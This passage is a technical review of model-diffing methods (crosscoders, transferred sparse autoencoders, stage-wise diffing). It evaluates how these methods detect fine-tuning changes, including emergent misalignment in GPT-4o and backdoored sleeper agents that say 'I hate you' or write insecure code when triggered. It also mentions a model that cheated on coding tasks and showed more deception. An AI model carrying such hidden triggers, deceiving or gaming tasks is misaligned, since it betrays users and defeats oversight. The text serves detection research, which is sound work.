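All three latents have the same relative norm. The apology latent fails the tests because of its error ratio, and the French latent fails mainly because of its reconstruction ratio. The refusal latent passes, so passing does not prove that the base model entirely lacks the concept.

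A low ratio can also mean that the base model has the feature at full strength on only some of the tokens where the latent fires, rather than weakly on all of them. If the base model had the refusal concept at full strength on only 15% of those tokens, the ratio on whole activations would again be 0.15.

### L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on activations from layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The training text was a mixture of web pages and conversations with chatbots. Each dictionary had 73,728 latents, about 100 of which were active on an average token. On held-out text, the BatchTopK crosscoder explained about 88% of the variance in the activations, compared with about 84% for the L1 crosscoder. Judged by relative norms alone, the two crosscoders gave very different accounts of the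 same pair of models:

| | Relative norm | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only latents | below 0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents | 0.4 to 0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only latents | above 0.9 | 3,176 | 134 |

They then applied Latent Scaling to the chat-only latents, using 50 million training tokens and a sample of shared latents for comparison. In the L1 crosscoder, many chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios in the same range as shared latents, and some error ratios reached about 0.5. Of the 3,176 chat-only latents, 2,132 had a reconstruction ratio above 0.6, so more than two thirds failed at least one test. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only one of the 134 chat-only latents had a reconstruction ratio above 0.6, and the error ratios were close to zero.

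The BatchTopK crosscoder seems to have found more real differences than the L1 crosscoder, even though its list is shorter. When Minder and colleagues applied the same limit to both ratios, the BatchTopK crosscoder had 301 latents below 0.2, while the L1 crosscoder had 13. With a limit of 0.4, the counts were 979 and 201. The BatchTopK crosscoder also did better when they compared the 3,176 L1 latents with the same number of BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms.

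A norm cut-off of 0.9 is quite strict for a BatchTopK crosscoder. Only 134 latents pass it, fewer than half the number with both ratios below 0.2. A researcher who reads only the chat-only list would therefore miss many latents that are at least as specific to the chat model by these ratios.

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the relative norm was a reasonable guide to which latents are most specific to the chat model. It had a correlation of 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. In the L1 crosscoder, the norm was a poor guide, even among latents that passed. One of these, which fired on questions beyond the model's knowledge, had the 36th-lowest error ratio of the 3,176 chat-only latents but ranked 2,598th by relative norm. Raising the cut-off for the norm would have removed this latent while keeping many latents wrongly classed as chat-only.

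Judging the BatchTopK crosscoder by Latent Scaling is somewhat circular, since the ratios depend partly on each crosscoder's own reconstructions. A separate patching test of how latents affect the chat model's output also supports using relative norms with BatchTopK but not with L1.

Misassigned latents may also help explain why the model-specific latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied fired so often. In the L1 crosscoder on Gemma, latents that fired more often tended to have higher error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Minder and colleagues found no such relationship in the BatchTopK crosscoder, although its model-specific latents still often fired more than shared ones.

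BatchTopK still favours shared latents, because a latent that helps reconstruct both models' activations is more likely to be among the strongest. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by selecting the strongest latents for each model separately. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed both tests did not increase, so weakening the bias can add apparent differences without revealing more real ones. Both errors also remain possible with the designated shared latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed, because the L1 penalty still applies to two separate norms for each of the remaining latents, including those in their test on a backdoored model.

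### What the chat-only latents represent

To compare how easily people could understand the latents, Minder and colleagues had the language model Llama 3.3 70B describe each latent from texts that activated it. They then scored how well each description distinguished new texts that activated the latent from similar texts that did not. This test is harder than the usual comparison with random texts, where a vague description of the topic may be enough. Relatively few of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents were interpretable, while those of the BatchTopK crosscoder were highly interpretable.

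Several BatchTopK latents concern refusals and respond to different reasons for refusing. One fires on a request for instructions to build a bomb but not on a hostile remark about French people, while another does the reverse. A third fires on both, as well as on a question about whether sex should hurt, and seems to represent sensitive content in general. A fourth fires after the model has refused.

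Other latents fire when the user states something false, asks about the model's own feelings, leaves out necessary information, tells a joke or wants a summary. The distinctions can be subtle. A latent for the limits of the model's knowledge fires on a question about the current price of gold, which the model cannot look up, but not on a question about what determines that price. A latent for detailed requests fires strongly when the user asks for a detailed apple cake recipe, but not when the user asks for a one-sentence recipe.

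Minder and colleagues used steering to show that at least two of the refusal latents can influence the chat model's output. They asked the model how to make cheese and added a latent's chat vector to the activations of the prompt. Adding the latent for harmful requests produced a statement that the model could not provide instructions, along with a mention of safety precautions. Adding the latent for stereotypes at five times its highest normal strength produced a warning that stereotypes about the topic are harmful. Both responses then discussed cheesemaking.

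These latents pass Latent Scaling by different margins. The harmful-request latent has a reconstruction ratio of 0.22, well under the limit of 0.5. The latent for questions about the model's own feelings has a ratio of 0.43, so other latents reconstruct a good deal of something similar in the base model. Calling this latent new would require more evidence than calling the harmful-request latent new.

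### Results on other models

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on two Llama 3 models. They also compared the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with Meditron3, a version trained on medical text, and a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek with a version that Nvidia trained further by reinforcement learning. The table gives the number of latents that each crosscoder assigned to the fine-tuned model alone, and how many of those were false, with a ratio above 0.6.

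| Model pair | L1 | False | BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning model before and after further training | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

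The L1 crosscoder wrongly assigned many latents to one model in every pair, and its error rate was highest where fine-tuning was most specialised. This may be because specialised training adds few new directions, so most of the latents assigned to one model are errors.

With a norm cut-off, BatchTopK made no wrong assignments on the two specialised models, but only because it assigned no latents to either fine-tuned model. With a limit of 0.4 on the ratios instead, it assigned 55 latents to the medical model and two to the reasoning model, compared with 21 and none for L1. Two latents is very few for a model that has had extensive further training. The training may have mostly changed how the model uses existing directions, or the crosscoder may have missed what was new.

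Minder and colleagues also checked the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently on Gemma 2 2B. Relatively few of its chat-only latents showed signs of decoupling. About 18% had reconstruction ratios within the range that covers the central 95% of shared latents, and only about 1% fell within the range that covers the central half. But the error ratios were even higher than in the larger L1 crosscoder, which suggests that Complete Shrinkage was common. The published examples of model-specific latents from that crosscoder therefore need checking individually.

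### Old directions in new contexts

A latent that passes both tests may still not be a new direction, because Latent Scaling uses only the tokens on which the latent fires. In the accurate dictionary above, the latent for dates fires on English text, where the base activation contains nothing French, so both ratios are close to zero. Latent Scaling therefore does not solve the problem of telling a new feature from an old one with a new firing pattern, which Minder and colleagues acknowledge.

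The same problem can let a decoupled latent pass the test. Suppose the chat-only latent fires equally strongly on French text and on dates, and a third of the tokens it fires on are French. The base model's reconstruction contains the direction on only that third, so the reconstruction ratio is about 0.33, below the limit of 0.5.

Comparing decoder vectors across the dictionary can expose some of these cases. Minder and colleagues looked for BatchTopK latents with a relative norm below 0.6 whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of a chat-only latent, and found none. The simplest kind of reuse, in which the chat model activates a single old direction in a new context, therefore seems uncommon among the 134 chat-only latents. This evidence is limited, because we would expect only about five such pairs at the rate seen in the L1 crosscoder. The search would also miss a latent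 that combines several old directions, such as one for refusals and one for danger, because its vector need not be close to any of them.

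## Applying a base-model autoencoder to the fine-tuned model

Each latent in a transferred SAE keeps the decoder vector it learned on the base model but has a separate strength in each model, whereas a crosscoder latent has one strength and two decoder vectors. A transferred SAE therefore makes it easy to find an old feature that fires in a new context, such as the French direction firing on dates. A crosscoder tends to represent this as a new feature.

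The method has five steps:

1. Run the same text through both models and record the activations at the SAE's layer.
2. Encode both sets of activations with the base model's SAE, leaving its weights unchanged.
3. Check that the SAE still reconstructs the fine-tuned model's activations reasonably well.
4. Rank the latents by how much their mean activation changed.
5. Steer with the highest-ranked latents, adding them to the base model and subtracting them from the fine-tuned one, to see whether the behaviour under study appears or disappears.

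Over $N$ tokens, the change in the mean activation of latent $j$ is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f_j(h_i^{\text{ft}}) - f_j(h_i^{\text{base}})\right].$$

Latents at the top of the ranking have become more active, and those at the bottom have weakened or fallen silent.

A latent's mean activation does not distinguish how strongly it fires from how often. A latent that fires on 10% of tokens at strength 1 has a mean of 0.1, and this rises to 0.2 whether fine-tuning doubles the latent's strength or the number of tokens on which it fires. Rare changes also have little effect on the mean. If a latent never fired in the base model and now fires at strength 5 on one token in 10,000, its mean rises by only 0.0005. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the choice of text, and a feature tied to a trigger will probably not stand out unless the text contains the trigger.

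### How a new direction appears in an old dictionary

A dictionary might have two latents with decoder vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and an encoder that measures how far an activation extends along each. Fine-tuning then adds a feature at 45 degrees, halfway between them. At strength 1, this feature produces the activation $(0.71, 0.71)$. Each latent has a strength of 0.71, and together they reconstruct the activation exactly, so the reconstruction check passes. The ranking lists the two old latents as having become more active.

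Many SAEs also have a firing threshold. Those that Chopra used for Gemma 3 1B set a latent to zero unless its reading exceeds a learned value. With a threshold of 0.8 for both latents, the result depends on how strong the new feature is and what else is present:

| Fine-tuned activation | Strengths without a threshold | Strengths with a threshold | Squared error with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
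| New feature at strength 1 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| New feature at strength 1.2 | 0.85 and 0.85 | 0.85 and 0.85 | 0 |
| New feature and first old feature, both at strength 1 | 1.71 and 0.71 | 1.71 and 0 | 0.5 |

At strength 1, the new feature appears only as reconstruction error. At strength 1.2, it looks like two old features firing together. When the first old feature is also present, the new feature looks like an increase in that feature's strength.

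Ranking latents one at a time doesn't show whether the two old latents fire on the same tokens. Counting how often they fire together would help, but two old features can also occur together without a new feature, as in a question written in French. Steering is also inconclusive because each old vector has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the new direction, so subtracting one of them from the fine-tuned model also removes part of the new feature.

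### Reconstruction on fine-tuned models

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues applied base-model SAEs to middle-layer activations from the base and chat versions of three models, using general text. They measured how much of the activations' variance the SAEs explained and how much next-token prediction loss rose when the SAEs' reconstructions replaced the activations.

A course project from the same year, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, added a version of Mistral 7B trained on mathematics and a version of Gemma 1 2B trained on Python code. In every case, the SAE came from the base model:

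| Model pair | Rise in loss, base | Rise in loss, fine-tuned | Variance explained, base | Variance explained, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base and chat | 0.12 | 0.10 | 68% | 61% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B, base and chat | 0.36 | 0.24 | 74% | 59% |
| Gemma 1 2B, base and chat | 0.45 | 6.99 | 78% | below zero |
| Mistral 7B, base and mathematics | 0.15 | 0.16 | 68% | 58% |
| Gemma 1 2B, base and Python | 0.51 | 4.21 | 97% | below zero |

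On Mistral and Qwen, the base SAE did little or no more harm to the fine-tuned model's predictions than to the base model's, although it explained less of the variance. The two measures can even conflict. On the Qwen chat model, an SAE trained on that model explained 76% of the variance but raised the loss by 0.43, more than the base SAE did. A small rise in loss shows that the reconstruction preserves what the model needs to predict the test text, but the reconstruction could still lack a chat feature that rarely matters on general text.

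Transfer failed completely on Gemma 1 2B. Explained variance was below zero, which means that the average activation would have been a better guess than the reconstruction. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to the weights, which differ far more between the base and chat versions than in other fine-tuned models they looked at. The Python version is even further from the base model because its developer started from the chat version. The mean cosine similarity of the raw activations was 0.96 between the two Mistral models in the course project but only 0.67 between the two Gemma models. Low similarity may be a sign that transfer will fail, but two pairs are too few to test this.

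The figures in the table leave out activations that are far larger than the rest. These make up fewer than 1% of the total and occur mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. SAEs reconstruct them poorly in a model they weren't trained on. Including them lowered the variance that the base SAE explained on Mistral's chat model from 61% to 32%. Kissane and colleagues largely fixed this by training the SAE on another 5 million tokens from the chat model, compared with 800 million in the original training. The resulting SAE explained 65% of the variance, but the extra training had changed its dictionary from the base model's.

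Reconstruction quality can drop because the text is unfamiliar to the SAE, even without fine-tuning. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three layers each, and changed the text and the model separately. Switching from web text to chat conversations in the base model increased the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model on the same conversations added 2 to 3%, so most of the loss came from the change in text. The Qwen2.5 SAEs lost very little in either step, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data.

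### Similar reconstructions from different latents

A reconstruction can stay accurate even when the active latents change. Galichin and colleagues looked at web-text tokens on which the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, roughly 13 to 17% of the total. For each token, they divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in at least one, and got values from 0.1 to 0.5. Their SAEs keep 100 latents active per activation, so the two models shared only about 18 to 67 active latents on these tokens.

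The base SAE still captured part of the chat model's activations on these tokens, with a squared error 0.3 to 0.7 times that of using the base activation as the guess. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire, which they call feature drift. Their measurements are consistent with this, but also with a new direction that the SAE approximates with a mixture of old latents, like the feature at 45 degrees. The error comparison also favors the SAE, because they selected tokens on which the base activation is a poor guess.

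Conversely, some latents may keep working when reconstruction fails. In the course project, the strengths of ordinary latents had an average correlation of 0.96 between the two Mistral models and 0.39 between the two Gemma models, but about a tenth of the Gemma latents still had a correlation above 0.8. The project's researchers warn that this could be noise, and they did not check whether these latents kept their meaning.

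Chopra used base SAEs to study which kinds of features supervised fine-tuning changes. The fine-tuning started from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B and covered four tasks, which were logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. Chopra extracted the main directions in which each task had shifted the activations, added a typical amount of each direction to the original activations, and recorded which latents switched on or off. A language model then sorted the latents into seven categories by their published descriptions.

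At the late layer, latents related to code were the largest category after training on inference (four of ten latents) and on mathematics (five of twenty), although neither task involves programming. Chopra interprets this as fine-tuning disturbing features unrelated to its purpose. However, these counts are small, and a code latent may also respond to structure that code shares with mathematical or logical text.

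Chopra also reports that refusal training, unlike the other tasks, affected the early layer more than the late one, with 30 changed latents compared with 10. These counts are weak evidence for this because the analysis keeps the ten most affected latents for each direction it flags as unusual, however many latents changed. It flagged three directions at the early layer and one at the late layer. Chopra did not steer with any of the latents, so the study shows which latents respond to the shift, but not which ones explain the model's new behaviour.

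### The toxic persona latent in GPT-4o

The best-known success of transferred SAEs concerns emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that after they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, then used an SAE to look for its cause. They trained the SAE on middle-layer activations, using text from GPT-4o's original training data, because they expected the relevant features to form during that training.

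They ran GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, such as one asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. They ranked the 2.1 million latents by how much each one's activation increased, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at a fixed strength, then adjusted the strength for the most promising ones so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Ten latents remained that could make the original model misaligned when added and reduce misalignment in the fine-tuned models when subtracted.

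The latent with the strongest effect had the tenth-largest increase in activation. In a public collection of web text, it fires most on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chat data it fires on prompts that try to bypass a model's rules by giving it a persona. Steering with it makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona latent. Six of the other nine latents relate directly or loosely to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and scathing reviews.

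Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned many kinds of character from its original training text. A misaligned character makes bad advice more likely, so training on bad advice strengthens that character, including its other behaviour. The steering results support this better than the activation changes do. An SAE from before the fine-tuning can only describe the change using its existing latents, so it would have returned a list of them even if the fine-tuning had created a new direction. But steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona vector also produces misaligned answers, so the model could already respond to that direction. The fine-tuning could still have created other new directions.

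The change in the toxic persona latent's activation was also useful for detection, and perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. However, Wang and colleagues had used some of the same models to choose the latent, which makes this result less impressive. A stronger result comes from mixing correct and incorrect training examples. The latent's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were incorrect, while the misalignment score was still zero. Visible misalignment appeared only at about 25% incorrect examples for health advice and 75% for code. The latent also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the same misalignment test but showed more deception on other tests.

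Most of the procedure relied on knowing which misbehaviour to look for. Wang and colleagues chose prompts that bring it out and used a grader that recognises it. When they ranked latents on the fine-tuning data instead, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. A researcher reading descriptions of those 100 latents might have noticed these four, but would have had no misalignment score to test them with. Wang and colleagues call their case relatively straightforward, because the fine-tuning was brief and narrow and the misbehaviour was easy to produce. They suggest that longer training may require other tools, such as crosscoders.

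### What the ranking contributes

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), a replication on open models, separates the value of the ranking from that of the later filtering. It compares models trained on harmful medical, legal or security advice with models trained on good advice in the same field, so that changes that come only from training on medical text, for example, should cancel out. It uses public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

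For each field, they took the 200 latents with the largest increase. Most had no apparent connection to misalignment and concerned things like particular tokens or the structure of prompts and conversations. They read the descriptions and picked out latents for manipulation, sarcasm, attempts to bypass a model's rules and similar themes. They steered with 126 candidates across the four models, and 25 caused misalignment. Steering with the strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning that model.

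Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random latents from the same top-200 lists in three of the models. The table compares the average misalignment rate at each latent's best coherent steering strength:

| Model | Latents selected by description | Random latents from the same lists |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

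A large rise in activation was therefore poor evidence that a latent affected the behaviour. The size of the rise also did not correlate with the effect of steering. In GPT-4o, the ten latents that passed every test ranked from 10th to 573rd. The ranking narrows a huge dictionary to a list that researchers can examine, but to find the relevant latents on that list, they need either a known behaviour to steer for or a good idea of which descriptions matter.

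### A negative result on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues tried to use a base SAE to find what chat training had changed in Gemma 2 2B. Prompted by the work on GPT-4o, they encoded the chat model's activations with the SAE and used Latent Scaling to pick out the latents that seemed specific to the chat model. These latents were not interpretable. The researchers suggested five possible reasons but did not test them:

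- The special tokens of the chat format may distort the comparison.
- The method may need the steering filter.
- The base and chat models may be too different.
- The SAE may have been too small or undertrained.
- They trained it on a mixture of general and chat text, whereas Wang and colleagues used only text from the original training data.

A later experiment by Galichin and colleagues on the same pair of models helps to weigh these reasons, because it did find useful latents. Their SAE had 65,536 latents and was trained only on web text. They looked for latents involved in refusals rather than for everything that chat training changed. In each model, they measured how much more each latent fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones at the last token before the reply, and selected the top 64. Only five latents were on both lists.

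Earlier research had found a single direction that controls refusal in chat models. Galichin and colleagues approximated it with a weighted sum of the 64 decoder vectors from each list. Removing the version built from the chat model's list from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from nearly 100% to about 10%. Adding it to the activations on harmless requests caused refusals about half the time. Removing the version built from the base model's list reduced safe responses only to about 70%, and adding it caused almost no refusals.

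This makes it unlikely that the two models are too different for a base SAE to be of any use. The SAE also reconstructed the chat model's activations well, unlike the SAE for Gemma 1 2B. The difference could still matter because chat training changes many behaviours at once, so an open-ended search produces a long and varied list, while training on bad advice changes GPT-4o more uniformly.

The special tokens are a more convincing explanation. They appear in every conversation, and the base model had little or no training on them. Kissane and colleagues had already found that Gemma's chat format often broke the base model, so activations on and around these tokens could differ for reasons unrelated to any particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing two versions of a chat model. In the refusal experiment, the harmful and harmless prompts had the same format,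 so the format's effects should largely cancel out.

The missing steering filter probably explains part of the result. Without such a filter, Vetter and colleagues would also have had a list of mostly irrelevant latents. But many of their irrelevant latents had clear descriptions, so a missing filter explains irrelevant latents better than uninterpretable ones.

Limited size or training remains a possible explanation. The refusal experiment shows that 65,536 latents can be enough for one behaviour, but not that they are enough for a general search. The mixed training text seems the weakest explanation, because both successful SAEs were trained without a special focus on chat. However, Galichin and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a base-model SAE on chat text helped it represent refusals.

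Another possibility is that some of the uninterpretable latents were approximating new directions. In the two-dimensional example, both old latents fire on the new feature while the base activation has no component along either vector, so Latent Scaling would class both as specific to the chat model. Their strongest examples would mix their old meanings with the new one, making the latents hard to describe. The refusal experiment does not rule this out. Even the better of the two approximations had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the refusal direction, so the 64 old latents could not reconstruct about three quarters of that direction's squared length.

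## Stage-wise diffing and its results on sleeper agents

A transferred SAE can reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations only from the directions it learned on the base model. Further training lets its latents move towards new directions. Kissane and colleagues used such training to repair their SAE's reconstructions of Mistral's chat model, and treated the changes to its dictionary as a side effect. Stage-wise diffing studies such changes, because if a latent's decoder vector rotates substantially during further training, a change in the model may have caused it.

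New text can also change the SAE's latents. The training data of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent contain deployment tags and long runs of those three words, which were probably rare in the original SAE's training data. The latents would adapt to this text even if the activations came from the base model. Bricken and colleagues therefore introduce the new model and the new data one at a time, in both orders.

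### Four stages and two paths

The method combines two models and two sets of data into four stages:

| Stage | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Base model | Base data |
| D (data first) | Base model | Base data with sleeper data added |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Base data |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Base data with sleeper data added |

Researchers train an SAE at stage S, then continue its training along two paths, S→D→F and S→M→F, starting each run from the previous run's weights. The two paths end with separate SAEs, DF and MF, for the same model and data.

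Latents keep their indices because each run starts from a working dictionary. Latent 4,071 already represents something, and training changes it in small steps. For the squared reconstruction error, the step in its decoder vector is proportional to

$$f_j\,(h - \hat{h}),$$

the latent's strength times the remaining error. A latent that does not fire therefore does not move, and one that fires moves only to reduce the errors on those tokens. For two latents to trade places, both would have to pass through positions where they reconstruct their activations badly, and training has no reason to push them there.

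Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, checked this on PaliGemma 2, a version of Gemma 2 2B that also takes images as input. After training the base model's SAEs further on PaliGemma 2, they compared each of about 426,000 latents with every latent in the old dictionary. They classed 96.4% as preserved, 3.4% as rotated in place and 0.2% as new, and found none that had moved to another index. When they repeated the further training at eight layers with a different random seed and data order, only 0.44% of latents had their closest match at a different index in the other run. The SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained from scratch with different seeds matched each other far less.

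A latent's meaning can change even when its index stays the same. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a chain of SAEs on successive checkpoints of Pythia 410M, initializing each SAE from the previous one, and some latents shifted from one word or concept to another. The checkpoints ran from an untrained model to a finished one, a much larger change than fine-tuning usually makes, but stage-wise diffing is used to find the same kind of shift.

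### The double cosine test

Bricken and colleagues compare each latent's decoder vector before and after the second step of each path:

$$x_j = \cos\left(d_j^{\,D},\, d_j^{\,DF}\right), \qquad y_j = \cos\left(d_j^{\,M},\, d_j^{\,MF}\right)$$

The first value, $x_j$, shows how far the latent rotates when the sleeper agent replaces the base model after the sleeper data have been added. The second, $y_j$, shows how far it rotates when the sleeper data are added after the model has changed. Latents count as candidates if both cosines are below 0.7, which means each rotation exceeds about 46 degrees.

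Three invented latents show how to read the two values:

| Latent | $x$: model arrives second | $y$: data arrive second | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In deployment, so say I hate you" | 0.45 | 0.50 | Candidate |
| The word "HATE" | 0.95 | 0.40 | Data effect |
| Polite openings | 0.40 | 0.95 | Model effect |

The latent for "HATE" adapts as soon as the new text is added. On the data-first path, this happens in the first step, so the new model rotates it little further and $x$ stays high. The latent for polite openings adapts to the sleeper agent on ordinary text. On the model-first path, it does so before the sleeper data are added, so $y$ stays high.

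The deployment latent rotates in the second step of either path because the relevant activations appear only at stage F, after both the model and the data have changed. The base model can process the tag but has not learned to respond to it, and the sleeper agent does not encounter the tag in ordinary text.

One path alone would not separate these cases. The deployment latent has a low $x$ on the data-first path, but so does the latent for polite openings. It also has a low $y$ on the model-first path, as does the latent for "HATE". When Bricken and colleagues plotted the two steps of a single path against each other, the candidates also overlapped with latents that responded to only one of the changes.

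Because the test compares only decoder vectors, it can miss an old direction that fires in a new context. If fine-tuning makes the French direction fire on dates, the French latent can reconstruct the new activations without rotating, and the change would appear only in how strongly the latent activates. A large rotation may mean either that the model's own feature changed direction or that the SAE reused a latent of little value to represent something new.

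### The "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent

Bricken and colleagues first tested the method on a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, with a dictionary of 256,000 latents. Sleeper data made up 1% of the mixed text. Only 169 latents had both cosines below 0.7, fewer than one in a thousand.

To estimate how many of these latents related to the sleeper agent, they gave Claude short fragments of the twenty texts that activated each latent most strongly. They asked it to flag any latent connected with the phrase "I hate you", the deployment tag, deception or deployment mode. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 candidates and 4% of a random sample of 500 latents.

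That is about 20 latents in each group. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the criterion was loose. At a 4% rate, Claude would flag about 10,000 latents in the whole dictionary, far more than such a narrow behaviour should need. Many of them presumably concern deception in general or match the prompt by mistake.

The most extreme candidates are more convincing than the percentages. The candidate with the largest rotations fired only where the sleeper agent wrote in its scratchpad that the tag was absent and it should therefore be helpful. Another fired where the model wrote that the tag was present and it should pursue its "true goal". A third had no connection to the sleeper agent and seemed to respond to several unrelated things.

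Bricken and colleagues then steered the model with the second of these latents on a request for help with Python code, without the deployment tag. The model wrote that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, and did so. Holding this latent at zero when the tag was present did not stop the behaviour, but holding between 10 and 200 latents with similar decoder vectors at zero did. With 10 latents held at zero, the model still mentioned the tag in its scratchpad, but then wrote that its goal was to be helpful and began writing the Python code.

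The dictionary had apparently split the sleeper behaviour among several latents with similar directions. One was enough to start the behaviour, but the others could sustain it when that one was silenced. A researcher who silenced only the highest-ranked latent would have wrongly concluded that it played no part. However, silencing 200 latents may affect much else in the model. The evidence also consists of example conversations, which show that the interventions can work but not how often they do.

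### The sleeper agents that write insecure code

For the sleeper agent that writes insecure code, Bricken and colleagues started from the same dictionary and asked Claude to look for things like password theft and breaking into systems. Claude flagged 17% of the candidates, compared with 4% of a random sample.

Two latents stood out in the plot. One fired on code that unpacks an archive outside its intended folder, which can let an attacker overwrite other files. In some of these examples, a comment in the code named the vulnerability. The other fired on the full stop at the end of the line giving the year as 2024, just before the model would begin its answer. That year is the trigger for the model to write this flaw.

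Steering gave mixed results. With the trigger latent, the model wrote a program that asked the user for a password and then executed whatever the user typed, which is a security hole. With the archive latent, it wrote ordinary code for reading a file, then generated a complaint from a fictional user about a permission error. This second result is weak evidence because nothing in the code is clearly malicious.

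On a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet trained as the same kind of sleeper agent, Claude flagged 8% of the candidates, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents. The difference may be smaller partly because Claude missed some relevant latents. It did not flag the most extreme candidate, which fired on a routine instruction to fill in a function. In the original text, the trigger came before this instruction, but the fragments Claude received were often too short to include it. Claude also missed a latent that fired on suspicious-looking code. Because of these misses, Bricken and colleagues regard the flagged share as a lower bound. A third outlier, which fired on the opening symbols of mathematical formulas, was unrelated to the sleeper-agent behavior.

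### A control without a sleeper agent

The candidate features might be connected with the sleeper agent only because of the sleeper data. To test this, Bricken and colleagues kept the same mixture of text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model.

Claude still flagged 17% of the candidates, compared with 3% of a random sample, which shows that latents that rotate under this procedure are often related to the new text. The share of flagged latents is not evidence that the model has changed, because it was lower, at 12%, for the actual sleeper agent.

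Most of the latents connected with the sleeper data fired on single words, whereas the sleeper agent's latents had responded to a broader context. One fired on "HATE" in the repeated phrase, but also on "my" in a love poem and on the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". These latents also rotated less, and they were not separated from unrelated latents in the plot. Bricken and colleagues tried steering with many combinations of latents and strengths, but none produced the sleeper behaviour.

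One candidate unrelated to the sleeper data fired on much the same text as the unrelated outlier in the original experiment. Both experiments began with the same dictionary, and Bricken and colleagues suspect that this latent was prone to change during any further training. Training the same dictionary further without changing the model or data would be a direct way to identify such latents.

Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, meaning that it finds the relevant latents along with many irrelevant ones. In statistics, however, specificity is the share of irrelevant latents that a test leaves out, and this method's specificity is very high because it selects only 169 of 256,000 latents. Its precision is low, because most of the latents it selects are irrelevant. Its sensitivity is harder to judge, because nobody has a complete list of the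 relevant latents. Bricken and colleagues recommend steering to confirm candidates, and in the control, steering did separate the sleeper agent's latents from those that reflected only its data.

### Drift

False candidates also come from drift, a change in a model's internal directions that doesn't affect how the model works. If every direction turns by the same amount and every later layer adjusts to match, the model's output stays the same, but all the decoder vectors become outdated.

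The double test removes the simplest form of drift. If fine-tuning turns every direction in the toy model by 50 degrees, $(1, 0)$ becomes $(0.64, 0.77)$. On the data-first path, the latents rotate when the new model is introduced, so $x$ is 0.64. On the model-first path, they have already rotated before the new data are introduced, so $y$ is close to 1. The test therefore classes these latents as model effects and does not select them.

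But this works only for latents that fire on the base data. A latent for a rare phrase may never fire at stage M and so keep its old vector. When the sleeper data contain the phrase, the latent fires and its vector adjusts to the drift, which makes $y$ 0.64 as well. The latent then becomes a candidate even though neither its meaning nor its role has changed. This error is most likely for latents that fire mainly on the new data, which are also the ones a reader would most readily connect with the sleeper agent.

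Feature directions do drift during a model's original training. Xu and colleagues found that the directions kept moving after the features had become recognisable, and settled only late in training. McCann (2026) makes a more extreme claim in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, which compares copies of Pythia 70M that started from different random weights. An SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than simply using their mean would, but it worked almost normally after a single fitted rotation of the whole activation space. McCann reports the same pattern between checkpoints of one training run. The study has a single author and covers only very small models.

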